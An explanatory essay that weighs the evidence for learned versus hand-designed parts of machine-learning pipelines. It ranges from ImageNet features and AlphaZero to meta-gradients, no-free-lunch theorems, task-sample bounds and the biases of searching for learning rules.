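# Learned versus hand-designed machine learning: the evidence from reinforcement learning algorithms, hyperparameters, architectures and data augmentation

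## The parts of a machine-learning pipeline and what it means to learn them

Machine learning means getting a computer program to improve at a task from data or experience, instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. The program is usually a neural network, a large formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts these numbers. The parts of a machine-learning pipeline determine what the network takes in, how its layers connect, how large each adjustment should be and what counts as an error. For most of the field's history, people have designed these parts by hand, using theory, intuition and trial and error.

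Many researchers expect machine-learning pipelines to become learned rather than hand-designed, as the behaviour they produce already has. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) saw a historical trend of learned pipelines replacing hand-designed ones, and expected it to reach the learning algorithms themselves. Judging that claim requires some care because "learned" can mean several different things.

### From raw data to update rule

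A pipeline starts with features, the quantities that a program computes from raw data before or during learning. In computer vision, researchers spent years writing detectors for edges and textures. Two famous feature sets, SIFT and HOG, turned a picture into lists of numbers, and the learning algorithm only learned how to use those numbers. Clune recounts that since about 2012 there has been enough data and computation for networks to learn their own features directly from pictures. This does not remove hand design entirely. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a neural encoder replaces hand-built features, the encoder becomes a new design choice.

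The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. A skip connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, is a typical human design. An architecture search program instead tries many arrangements and keeps those that are accurate after training.

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples, such as a photograph flipped or slightly rotated, so that the network learns to ignore differences that don't matter. A person can choose the alterations by hand, but *AutoAugment* (2018) describes a way to search for them automatically. A small controller network picks which image operations to apply, how often and how strongly. A second network trains on the altered pictures, and its accuracy on held-out pictures is used to improve the controller. Each set of choices the controller can make is called a policy,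 and *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) puts the number of possible policies at about 10³².

Hyperparameters are settings fixed outside ordinary training. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, cite an earlier judgement that it is "often the single most important hyper-parameter". A value that is too small slows training, and one that is too large can make it diverge.

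The optimizer turns gradients into parameter changes. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose a little. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Adam, a widely used hand-designed method, also keeps running averages of past gradients. A learned optimizer replaces these hand-designed rules with a neural network or a discovered formula. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, OPEN. For each parameter, OPEN takes in the current value, the gradient, six running averages over different time spans, how far training has progressed, the depth of the layer, and a measure of how dormant the downstream neuron has become.

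The last part is the loss or update rule, which defines what counts as an error and how the parameters change in response. This part is fairly simple in image classification, because the network's output can be compared with the correct label. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, so much more of the design work goes into the update rule.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

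G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps further away keeps about 37% of its weight, and at γ = 0.9 it keeps almost none. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) note in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that lower values often work better in practice, especially early in training, so a designer can't choose the best γ just from how far ahead the task requires an agent to look.

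A value function gives the expected return from a given state. The agent doesn't know the true value function, so it learns an estimate, usually by bootstrapping. It adds the rewards from the next few steps to its current estimate of the return after them, then moves its earlier prediction towards that total. A hyperparameter called λ controls how soon the estimate replaces the real rewards. At λ = 0, this happens after one step. At λ = 1, the agent uses only real rewards, which removes the error of the estimate but adds more noise.

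Policy gradient methods improve the policy directly. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the rest, in proportion to the advantage A, the amount by which an action beat expectations. The update follows the average of ∇log π(a|s) × A, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which reuses each batch of experience for several such steps. PPO also clips the objective, which removes the incentive to push an action's probability more than a set fraction ε from its old value. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a language model to reason. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value function, and measures each sampled answer against the average score of a group of answers to the same question.

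PPO and GRPO are both hand-designed update rules, and comparing them shows how hard it is to judge one part of a pipeline separately from the others. In DeepSeek-AI's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO when λ was 1.0. A reader who saw only the first result would have attributed the gap to the update rule, when it came largely from one hyperparameter. The same mistake is possible in any comparison of a learned rule with a hand-designed one.

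### The inner loop and the outer loop

Ordinary training of one model or agent, with the pipeline fixed, is the inner loop. An outer loop changes the pipeline itself according to how the inner loops turn out. The numbers that it adjusts are the meta-parameters, usually written η. They might be a single learning rate or all the weights of a neural network that serves as the update rule. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the outer objective as a search for the best η:

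η* = arg max over η of E[G]

The expectation E averages over environments and random starting parameters. G is an agent's expected return at the end of its "lifetime", after it has made all its updates with η. The outer loop therefore scores a rule only by how well the agents trained with it perform.

The environments in this average are the meta-training tasks. People choose them, along with the form that η can take, which fixes the search space. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a shift in human effort from writing the algorithm to building the environments and parameterizations from which a machine can learn one. The survey also notes that meta-learning needs far more data than ordinary learning, and that a rule fitted to its meta-training tasks may do worse on other tasks, which is why the score on unseen meta-test tasks is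 so important.

In the vision example, a modern network learns its features in the inner loop, by the same gradient descent that trains everything else, so no outer loop has to train thousands of networks to find them. Learning an optimizer or an update rule normally does need an outer loop. The success of learned features is therefore a somewhat different kind of evidence from what a forecast about learned algorithms requires, and I would not expect the two kinds of learning to need similar amounts of compute.

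### Four ways to search

The oldest method is to try different settings and compare the results. Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting, so three values for each of ten settings already make 59,049 combinations. Random search draws combinations at random. Schulman and colleagues did a small search of this sort when they designed PPO. They tested eleven versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, for a total of 231 training runs. They chose tasks that needed little compute because they had to search. On a scale where a random policy gets 0, clipping at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, and the version without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39.

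Evolution keeps a population of candidates, alters them at random and carries the better ones forward. A variant called evolution strategies suits candidates made of many numbers. It makes many copies of the meta-parameters, adds random noise to each, trains an agent with each copy, and moves the meta-parameters in the direction of the noise in the high-scoring copies. It needs only the final score, so the inner loop can be long and complicated. Evolution can also work on formulas, by swapping and mutating their terms. Researchers found the optimizer Lion this way, and Goldie and colleagues report that a single run of the search evaluated 30,000 candidate functions even though it started from hand-designed optimizers. They left such direct searches out of their own experiments because each candidate in reinforcement learning needs a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

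Meta-gradient methods use gradients to adjust η instead of trial and error. Most update rules are differentiable, so one can calculate how a trained agent's performance would change if η changed slightly.

Take one parameter θ and the loss ½aθ² with a = 2. The slope of this loss is 2θ. At θ = 1 the loss is 1 and the slope is 2, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.1 gives

θ = 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, with loss 0.8² = 0.64.

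That is the whole inner loop. The outer loop now needs the derivative of 0.64 with respect to the learning rate. By the chain rule it is the product of two numbers: the slope of the loss at the new point, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the rate at which the new θ moves as the learning rate grows, which is minus the old slope, −2. The product is −3.2. It is negative, so a larger learning rate would have given a lower loss. An outer step of size 0.05 changes the learning rate to

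0.1 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.26.

Starting again from θ = 1, one update now gives θ = 0.48 and a loss of about 0.23.

Baydin and colleagues use this derivative, which in general is minus the dot product of two successive gradients. Computing it requires storing one extra gradient and almost no additional computation. They apply it at every step of training instead of starting over. But somebody still had to pick the outer step of 0.05, and the new learning rate suits the task it came from but may not suit others. On a steeper loss with a = 20, an update from θ = 1 at a learning rate of 0.26 overshoots to θ = −4.2, and the loss rises from 10 to about 176.

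When the inner loop is long, applying the chain rule back through every update takes too much memory. Oh and colleagues therefore differentiate through a sliding window shorter than the agent's lifetime, while Xu and colleagues keep a fading running total of past effects. Goldie and colleagues note that cutting the calculation short biases the meta-gradient, and the outer loop may then give too little weight to a rule whose benefits come late.

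The newest method uses a large language model to propose candidates. In the version that Goldie and colleagues tested, the model starts from a hand-designed algorithm and a short description of the available inputs, writes a new candidate as code, receives the candidate's score after training, and writes the next one using the earlier results. Such searches typically evaluate tens of candidates, compared with thousands for evolution over formulas. Goldie and colleagues found the method efficient only when it had a good algorithm to start from.

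### Three things that go by the name "learned"

Some methods learn only a few settings. Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients to adjust γ and λ while an agent played Atari video games. People designed everything else, from the policy gradient to the optimizer, so the outer loop could not invent a new kind of update. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) goes further by having a neural network compute the target for the agent's updates.

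Learning a whole update rule as a network is more ambitious. Learned Policy Gradient, the rule of Oh and colleagues, is a recurrent network that runs backwards over a stretch of the agent's experience. Its inputs are the rewards, the ends of episodes, the discount factor, the probability of each chosen action and a vector of 30 numbers that the agent outputs for each state. It returns a signal for changing the policy and a target for the 30 numbers. Nobody specifies what those numbers should represent, so the outer loop has to find something like a value function or do without one. The designers still chose the inputs, the general form of the update and four extra terms that keep meta-training stable. They also set the agent's hyperparameters by hand on new environments. DiscoRL, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), is a much larger attempt of the same kind.

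Code written by a language model is learned in yet another sense. It is readable and easy to add to existing software. However, the model has trained on a vast amount of human writing, including research papers and code, and the search often starts from a human algorithm. When such code performs best, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the outer loop and how much from human ideas the model recombined. This matters a lot for any claim that search replaces human design, though hardly at all to someone who only wants a better algorithm.

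A gain from tuning γ supports the claim that automatic tuning works, but gives little support to the claim that networks will replace equations. A single win for a learned rule also settles little if its makers tuned the hand-designed rival less, or tested both on the tasks used in the search. I would give more weight to a learned part that beats the best hand-designed one with comparable total resources, on tasks the outer loop never used, and that practitioners then adopt. The evidence against a general trend would include a hand-designed rule that needs few resources and does equally well under the same conditions, or a part of the pipeline where hand-designed methods stayed ahead for years as compute grew. A general trend has to hold across parts, not just in the one where learning has done best, so we need to work out what would count as evidence for or against it in each.

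## The historical record: learned features and the argument drawn from them

Image recognition is the most often cited example of learned parts replacing hand-designed ones, and the change is visible in the results of an annual competition. Until 2012, the leading entries started from hand-designed features, the best known of which was SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform.

### What the hand-designed features computed

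*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes SIFT in four stages. The first stage blurs a picture by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. It then searches the resulting stack of images for points that are brighter or darker than all 26 neighbours: eight in the same layer and nine in each of the layers above and below. Such points tend to reappear when the same object is larger or smaller in the picture. The second stage discards unstable points. The third gives each remaining point a direction, based on how brightness changes around it, so that rotating the picture doesn't affect the result.

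The last stage describes the area around each point. The program divides this area into a 4 × 4 grid and measures, in each cell, how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions. That gives a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Scaling the vector to a fixed length removes the effect of contrast, and capping each number at 0.2 limits the effect of uneven lighting. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 such vectors. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) counts directions in a similar way, but over a regular grid instead of at selected points.

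Lowe chose these numbers partly by experiment. He tested different grid sizes and numbers of directions against a database of 40,000 points, and found that matching improved up to a 4 × 4 grid with eight directions and could get worse beyond that. He chose the cap of 0.2 by experiment too. In effect he ran a small outer loop by hand, so part of the difference between a hand-designed feature and a learned one is the number of candidates tried. Lowe also expected future systems to combine many types of feature, which was a reasonable extrapolation in 2004 and held for several years.

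### The 2012 result

The ImageNet competition gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 classes and scored their entries on the same hidden test pictures. An entry could make five guesses for each picture, and the top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning errors below come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) for the years up to 2013, and from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for later years. *Introduction to Computer Vision* also puts a trained person's error at about 5%.

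| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Learned | 2.25% |

AlexNet was a convolutional network with 60 million parameters. A convolutional network slides the same small detectors across the whole picture. AlexNet learned all of its detectors from raw colour values. The runner-up in 2012 used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

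Practice changed very quickly after that. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and one in 2012. By 2013 the vast majority of teams used convolutional networks. But that year's winner in object detection, a harder task in which the program must also locate each object, still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore its results.

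This is better evidence than most historical cases offer, because the teams used the same data and test. But nobody controlled for computation, and AlexNet's makers changed several other things. They trained on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. They also designed the architecture themselves, so the result shows that learned features can outperform hand-designed ones by a wide margin inside a pipeline otherwise built by hand.

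### Speech and board games

The record in speech recognition goes back further, to a 1970s competition that Sutton (2019) describes in *The Bitter Lesson*. It was sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce each sound. By Sutton's account, the statistical methods won, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and more computation. He gives no error rates, so this case is evidence of a trend towards learned methods but not of how large the gains were.

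Chess is a more awkward case. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton counts this as a victory for computation over human understanding, though he acknowledges that learning played little part in it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that strong chess programs of this kind judged positions with features that grandmasters had crafted, such as king safety and pawn structure. So Deep Blue is evidence that search scales well, but hardly evidence that learned parts replace hand-designed ones.

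The Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its successor AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design and used no human games, learning entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi.

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Tree search uses both to explore ahead, and returns improved move probabilities, π. After the game ends with result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

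l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the predicted result, the second brings the network's choice of moves closer to the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network thus learns from the search, and a better network in turn improves the search.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned evaluation made up for much less search. But the programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialized chips in the match, and 5,000 more had generated its practice games. We therefore can't conclude from the match which approach gets more from the same total resources.

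MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, also learned a model of how moves change the game, so its search no longer needed the rules to look ahead. But people still designed the tree search, the network's general form and the loss. From AlphaGo to MuZero, the learned parts came to include the judgement of positions, the practice games and the model of the game, but none of these systems learned its own learning rule.

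Silver and colleagues also report a small step in the opposite direction. AlphaGo Zero had tuned its search settings automatically, while AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for a noise level, which it scaled to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Other differences between the programs could explain that score, but dropping the automatic tuning evidently did no great harm. People who list examples of the trend have little reason to include cases like this.

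### Two arguments from the same history

Sutton starts from the falling cost of computation. Far more computation becomes available over slightly more than the length of a typical project, but researchers usually work as if the amount were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. From the historical record, he observes that researchers keep trying to build in their knowledge, that this always helps in the short term but later levels off and even holds back progress, and that the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that systems full of special knowledge become too complicated to benefit from general methods.

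He advises researchers to stop building in what people know about space, objects or symmetry and to "build in only the meta-methods" that can discover such things, though people would still have to design those meta-methods.

Clune wants to automate those as well. He describes three stages. Researchers first try to program a whole system, then hand-code some components and let learning combine them, and finally learn the entire system once there is enough data and computation. Vision is his clearest example, and he adds sound, touch, language and translation. He points to early successes in searching for architectures and hyperparameters, and infers that learning algorithms will be learned too.

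He proposes aiming for an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple process that would produce general AI, meaning AI about as smart as a person or smarter. It has what he calls three pillars: learning the architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and automatically generating the environments in which agents learn. With the third, which he considers the hardest and least studied, people would no longer choose the meta-training tasks either.

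Clune also argues that at least one process of this sort can work, because Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm and it produced human intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on the history of machine learning. He concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", which leaves open whether an artificial version would be practical.

He argued against the manual path on the grounds that it has two daunting phases. Researchers must first discover every necessary building block, and his deliberately incomplete table already lists dozens. Then they must combine the blocks, although a version of one block that works well with some blocks may fail with others. He thought this second phase might take a large team years or decades, in an effort like the Apollo program, but that scientific culture rewards small teams that publish often.

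Even so, Clune thought the automated path was only more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, and he was highly uncertain about this. He also expected manual design to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term, just as SIFT and HOG did before 2012. This is a fair reading of the vision case, but it makes his forecast hard to test. If hand-designed learning algorithms stay ahead for another ten years, that would fit his view about as well as the view that they will always stay ahead.

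### Where the human work went

Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks, a roboticist, pointed out that convolution is a human design. People built it into networks because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he thought that making a network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton agrees that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he takes this as a sign of how little human knowledge is left in them, while Brooks stresses how much that remaining knowledge matters.

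Brooks also argued that human work had moved rather than disappeared. People now assembled huge labelled datasets, chose an architecture and a training regime for each problem, and designed special chips. He compared the total cost, including computation and electricity, and concluded that every success so far had required substantial human ingenuity. Some of his warnings about hardware concerned the slowing progress of single chips. AlphaZero's developers had already got around that limit by using thousands of chips, though at the sort of expense he objected to.

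The objection is strong against the claim that designers will become unnecessary, but weaker against the narrower claim that a particular part will become learned. Nobody needs to write edge detectors for image classification any more, even if just as many people now work on datasets and architectures. A forecast about AI that designs its own learning algorithms depends on both claims, because the outer loop also has to take over the work that moves elsewhere.

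### Testing the claim about data

Vision transformers offered a way to test how much convolution matters. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and learns how much each patch should draw on every other, so it assumes far less about neighbouring pixels than a convolutional network does. If Sutton is right, it should perform worse than a convolutional network when data is scarce and better when data is plentiful.

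In the first large comparison, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020), transformers trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on about 300 million pictures, the transformers matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

Later work narrowed the gap for both small and large datasets. In *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers*, Touvron and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to competitive accuracy using only ImageNet, largely through stronger data augmentation and other changes to the training recipe. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith and colleagues (2023) pre-trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reported that they performed about as well as vision transformers for similar amounts of computation.

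So models with weaker assumptions do need more data or a better training recipe, as the first comparison suggested. The retests give much less support to Sutton's third observation, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, since convolution seems to have done no harm even at a very large scale. The vision transformer leaves more to learning than the convolutional networks it challenged, but people designed both, so the comparison tells us little about whether search will replace the people who design architectures.

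Large language models are even harder to classify. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they clearly use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he had described. If language models can count as either a success for the lesson or an example of the mistake, depending on how one views their training data, the lesson is not much use for predicting which system will win next.

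### A direction without a rate

In several fields, learned features and evaluations overtook hand-designed ones once researchers had enough data and computation, and by 2014 nearly every ImageNet team had switched to learned features. But most of the fields on Clune's list changed within a few years of one another by adopting the same technique, deep networks trained with gradient descent. These changes are therefore closer to one discovery applied many times than to five or six independent confirmations.

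The list also omits the number of attempts. Suppose researchers try to replace ten hand-designed parts and succeed with four, or try a hundred and succeed with four. A historian who collects famous successes would write the same account of both, although the next attempt is ten times more likely to work in the first case. Failed replacements rarely become famous, and many are never published.

Even someone who counted the failures would have trouble deciding when a method had failed for good. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes three pioneers of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that most of the field had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012. A careful survey in 2005 might have listed learned image features among the failures. We should therefore be slow to write off learned algorithms just because they lose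 today, but the dates of past successes don't reliably show how long to wait either. By Sutton's account, Go followed chess after about 20 years, and speech recognition took several decades to go from hidden Markov models to deep learning.

Learned features also come from the inner loop, where the network gets a correction from every example. AlphaZero's network received nearly 2.9 billion corrections in a training run of 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step. An outer loop that compares learning rules by their final scores would get one number from that entire run, and would need many more runs to identify which change to the rule had helped. Even with enough computation for those runs, it might not find a better rule.

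## Theory: what a search for learning algorithms can and cannot find

An outer loop can find a better learning rule only if one exists. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s are narrower than the claim people often cite them to prove, that no learning algorithm is better than any other.

### No free lunch

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe two versions of the no free lunch theorem. Wolpert and Schaffer proved that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples across all possible problems with two labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved that for every learner there is some task on which it will very probably do badly but which another learner would get entirely right. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states a form of the averaging theorem for any number of labels. With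 ten labels, every algorithm is wrong 90% of the time on average.

To see why, suppose the training data leave three inputs unlabelled, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label them. Whatever a learner predicts, one of the eight labellings agrees with all three predictions, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. The learner therefore gets an average of 12/8 = 1.5 predictions right out of three. A learner that ignores the training data also averages 1.5, because we treated all eight labellings as equally likely even after seeing the data.

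Real problems have much more structure than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more, while real datasets can be compressed a great deal. They also turned tables of data on clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned the correct labels more easily than random labels, so different kinds of problems seem to share some structure.

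The theorems therefore allow a learned algorithm to do better on the tasks people care about, and they limit hand-designed algorithms just as much. They also imply that any algorithm scoring above 50% on some problems must score below 50% on others, so its value depends on which problems it is used for.

### The best learner for a given set of tasks

A learner is Bayes-optimal if no other learner does better on average over the tasks, weighted by how likely each task is. For example, suppose each task is to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives the probability of another head as (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.8 after three heads in a row.

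Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how a network with memory can arrive at such a rule without anyone programming it. The training program repeatedly picks a coin and tosses it, and the network predicts each toss from the previous one and its own memory. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights to reduce the expected loss

E[ℓ] = Σ P(θ) Σ P(τ|θ) ℓ(π; τ)

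θ is the hidden task, here the coin's bias, τ is a sequence of tosses, and π is the network's prediction rule. The loss ℓ is the negative log of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. Because the network is not given θ, its best prediction is the average of the predictions for all possible coins, weighted by how well each coin fits the tosses so far, which is the Bayesian prediction. After meta-training, the network's weights stay fixed and all further learning happens in its memory.

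This works only if the network can represent the optimal predictor, its memory holds a sufficient summary of the past, and the outer loop samples many tasks and reaches the minimum. Ortega and colleagues call the last condition "a very strong assumption".

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task the agent chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, and must balance trying both against using the one that looks better. Each task lasted 20 steps and was simple enough that the exact optimum was known. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents, and runs with different starting weights converged on the same behaviour. This is strong support for the claim, but only on very small tasks, because nobody can compute the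 optimum on larger ones to check directly how close a network has come.

The result also concerns only algorithms that run in the memory of a network with fixed weights, but Learned Policy Gradient changes an agent's weights. Its designers also restricted its inputs and form. Even the rule of that form that performs best on average over the meta-training tasks could be far from Bayes-optimal.

### The number of tasks

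In practice an outer loop sees only a sample of the tasks. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out how large a sample is enough. A learner receives n related tasks, such as recognizing n different faces, with m labelled examples of each. It looks for features that suit all such tasks, using a network with W weights that outputs k features. Each task then adds its own simple function of those features. The features will do about as well on new tasks of the same kind, to within an error ε and with probability 1 − δ, if

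n ≥ O((1/ε²)[W log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)])

m ≥ O((1/ε²)[(k + 1 + W/n) log(1/ε) + (1/n) log(1/δ)])

where O hides a constant factor. Take W = 10,000 and k = 10. The term k + 1 + W/n is 10,011 for one task, 111 for 100 tasks and 21 for 1,000, so each task needs far fewer examples when many tasks share the work of finding features. But m does not appear in the first condition at all, which means that more data on the same tasks can't make up for having too few tasks.

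With ε = 0.1, the first condition is met with about 2.3 million tasks, before multiplying by the hidden constant. Reinforcement learning researchers often have a few dozen, though far fewer than 2.3 million may be enough. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) cautions that an upper bound alone can't establish that learning tasks together reduces the number of examples needed. In its model, extra tasks give no advantage if the learner already knows the true distribution. An outer loop therefore has little to gain where people have already built in the right assumption.

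Another kind of bound depends on the length of a rule's description instead of its number of weights. Goldblum and colleagues apply one to ordinary training examples, and the same reasoning works if each "example" is a whole task with a loss between 0 and 1. For a rule that takes K bits to write in a code fixed beforehand, the expected loss on new tasks exceeds the average loss on n independent tasks by at most

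√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. For a formula of 100 bits, 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, this is 0.19. For a network that takes 10,000 bits it is about 1.9, which guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 1. This is some reason to trust a short formula more than a large network that does equally well on the same tasks. However, the bound requires tasks drawn independently from one distribution, and a set of video games that people picked as a benchmark hardly meets that condition.

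### Short windows and long ones

Knowing that a good rule exists doesn't help much if the outer loop can't find it. Meta-gradient methods usually evaluate a rule over a window much shorter than a full training run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied how this affects the result in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They tuned only the learning rate and the momentum, which sets how much of the previous step carries over into the next.

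Their first test was an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters, noisy gradients, and a loss that was steep in some directions and shallow in others. They could calculate the expected loss exactly. A schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25. A schedule that always chose the best settings for the next step ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from fixed settings.

At a high learning rate, noise keeps the parameters bouncing around in the steep directions. Lowering the rate reduces this movement and immediately lowers the loss, so it looks better when loss is measured over a short window, but progress in the shallow directions then almost stops. Without noise, the greedy schedule, chosen to reduce loss over a short window, performed as well as the tuned one.

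Wu and colleagues then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that recognized handwritten digits, using windows of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule from the shortest window left a training loss more than 1,000 times that from the longest, though classification errors differed less drastically. The outer loop had ample computation, so searching harder for the same short-term objective would not have helped. They warn that a learned algorithm can contain a hidden schedule with the same fault. Even the shortest window, 100 steps, was five times as long as the 20 updates DiscoRL uses.

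A longer window creates a different problem, because small differences can compound from one update to the next. The meta-gradient through t updates contains a product of t matrices, each describing how the state after one update depends on the state before it. If each matrix stretches small differences by 10%, 100 of them multiply those differences by about 13,800. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) defines a predictability horizon as one divided by the fastest exponential growth rate, which is about ten steps for growth of 10% a step. Well beyond that horizon, a tiny change in the rule can lead to a completely different outcome.

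Metz, Freeman and colleagues observed this in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) when they trained a small digit-recognition network with a learned optimizer. Over a few updates, the loss varied smoothly with the optimizer's weights. Over many updates, it became jagged in places, and the variance of the meta-gradient grew exponentially there. The loss stayed smooth in many other directions, and they chose their illustration from ten candidates because it made the instability visible. In a separate test on a simulated walking robot, gradients through all 400 steps never produced a useful policy, but gradients through a narrow range of shorter windows did.

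*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* concludes that gradient descent is "unfit to produce learning systems". That conclusion is too strong, since Mikulik and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks that learned near-optimal strategies, though over only 20 steps.

Evolution strategies avoid the product of matrices because they use only final scores. Their random noise also averages over nearby rules, which smooths a jagged loss. But Metz and colleagues note that, in theory, the method loses efficiency in proportion to the number of parameters. For a rule with 10,000 meta-parameters, that could mean thousands of times as many training runs as a low-variance gradient would need. Evolution strategies are still the better choice when the variance of the gradient grows faster than this inefficiency.

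### Picking the best of many noisy scores

A search that picks the rule with the highest score also tends to overestimate how good that rule is, because scores are noisy. Suppose an outer loop tests 100 equally good rules with one training run each, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-scoring rule will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 rules the figure is about 3.2, so a larger search appears to find a larger improvement even when no rule is better than the others. Averaging 16 runs per rule divides these figures by 4, to about 0.6 and 0.8, but requires 16 times as many training runs.

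Usually some candidates really are better than others. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise in a single run is still 1 point, and there is enough computation for 1,600 runs. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average candidate.

| Use of 1,600 runs | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 rules, one run each | 3.8 points | 0.75 points |
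| 100 rules, 16 runs each | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |

The search that reported the better result found the worse rule. Rerunning a search's top-scoring rule with new random seeds would correct its score, but the search may already have rejected a better candidate. Searches over code written by language models need the same check.

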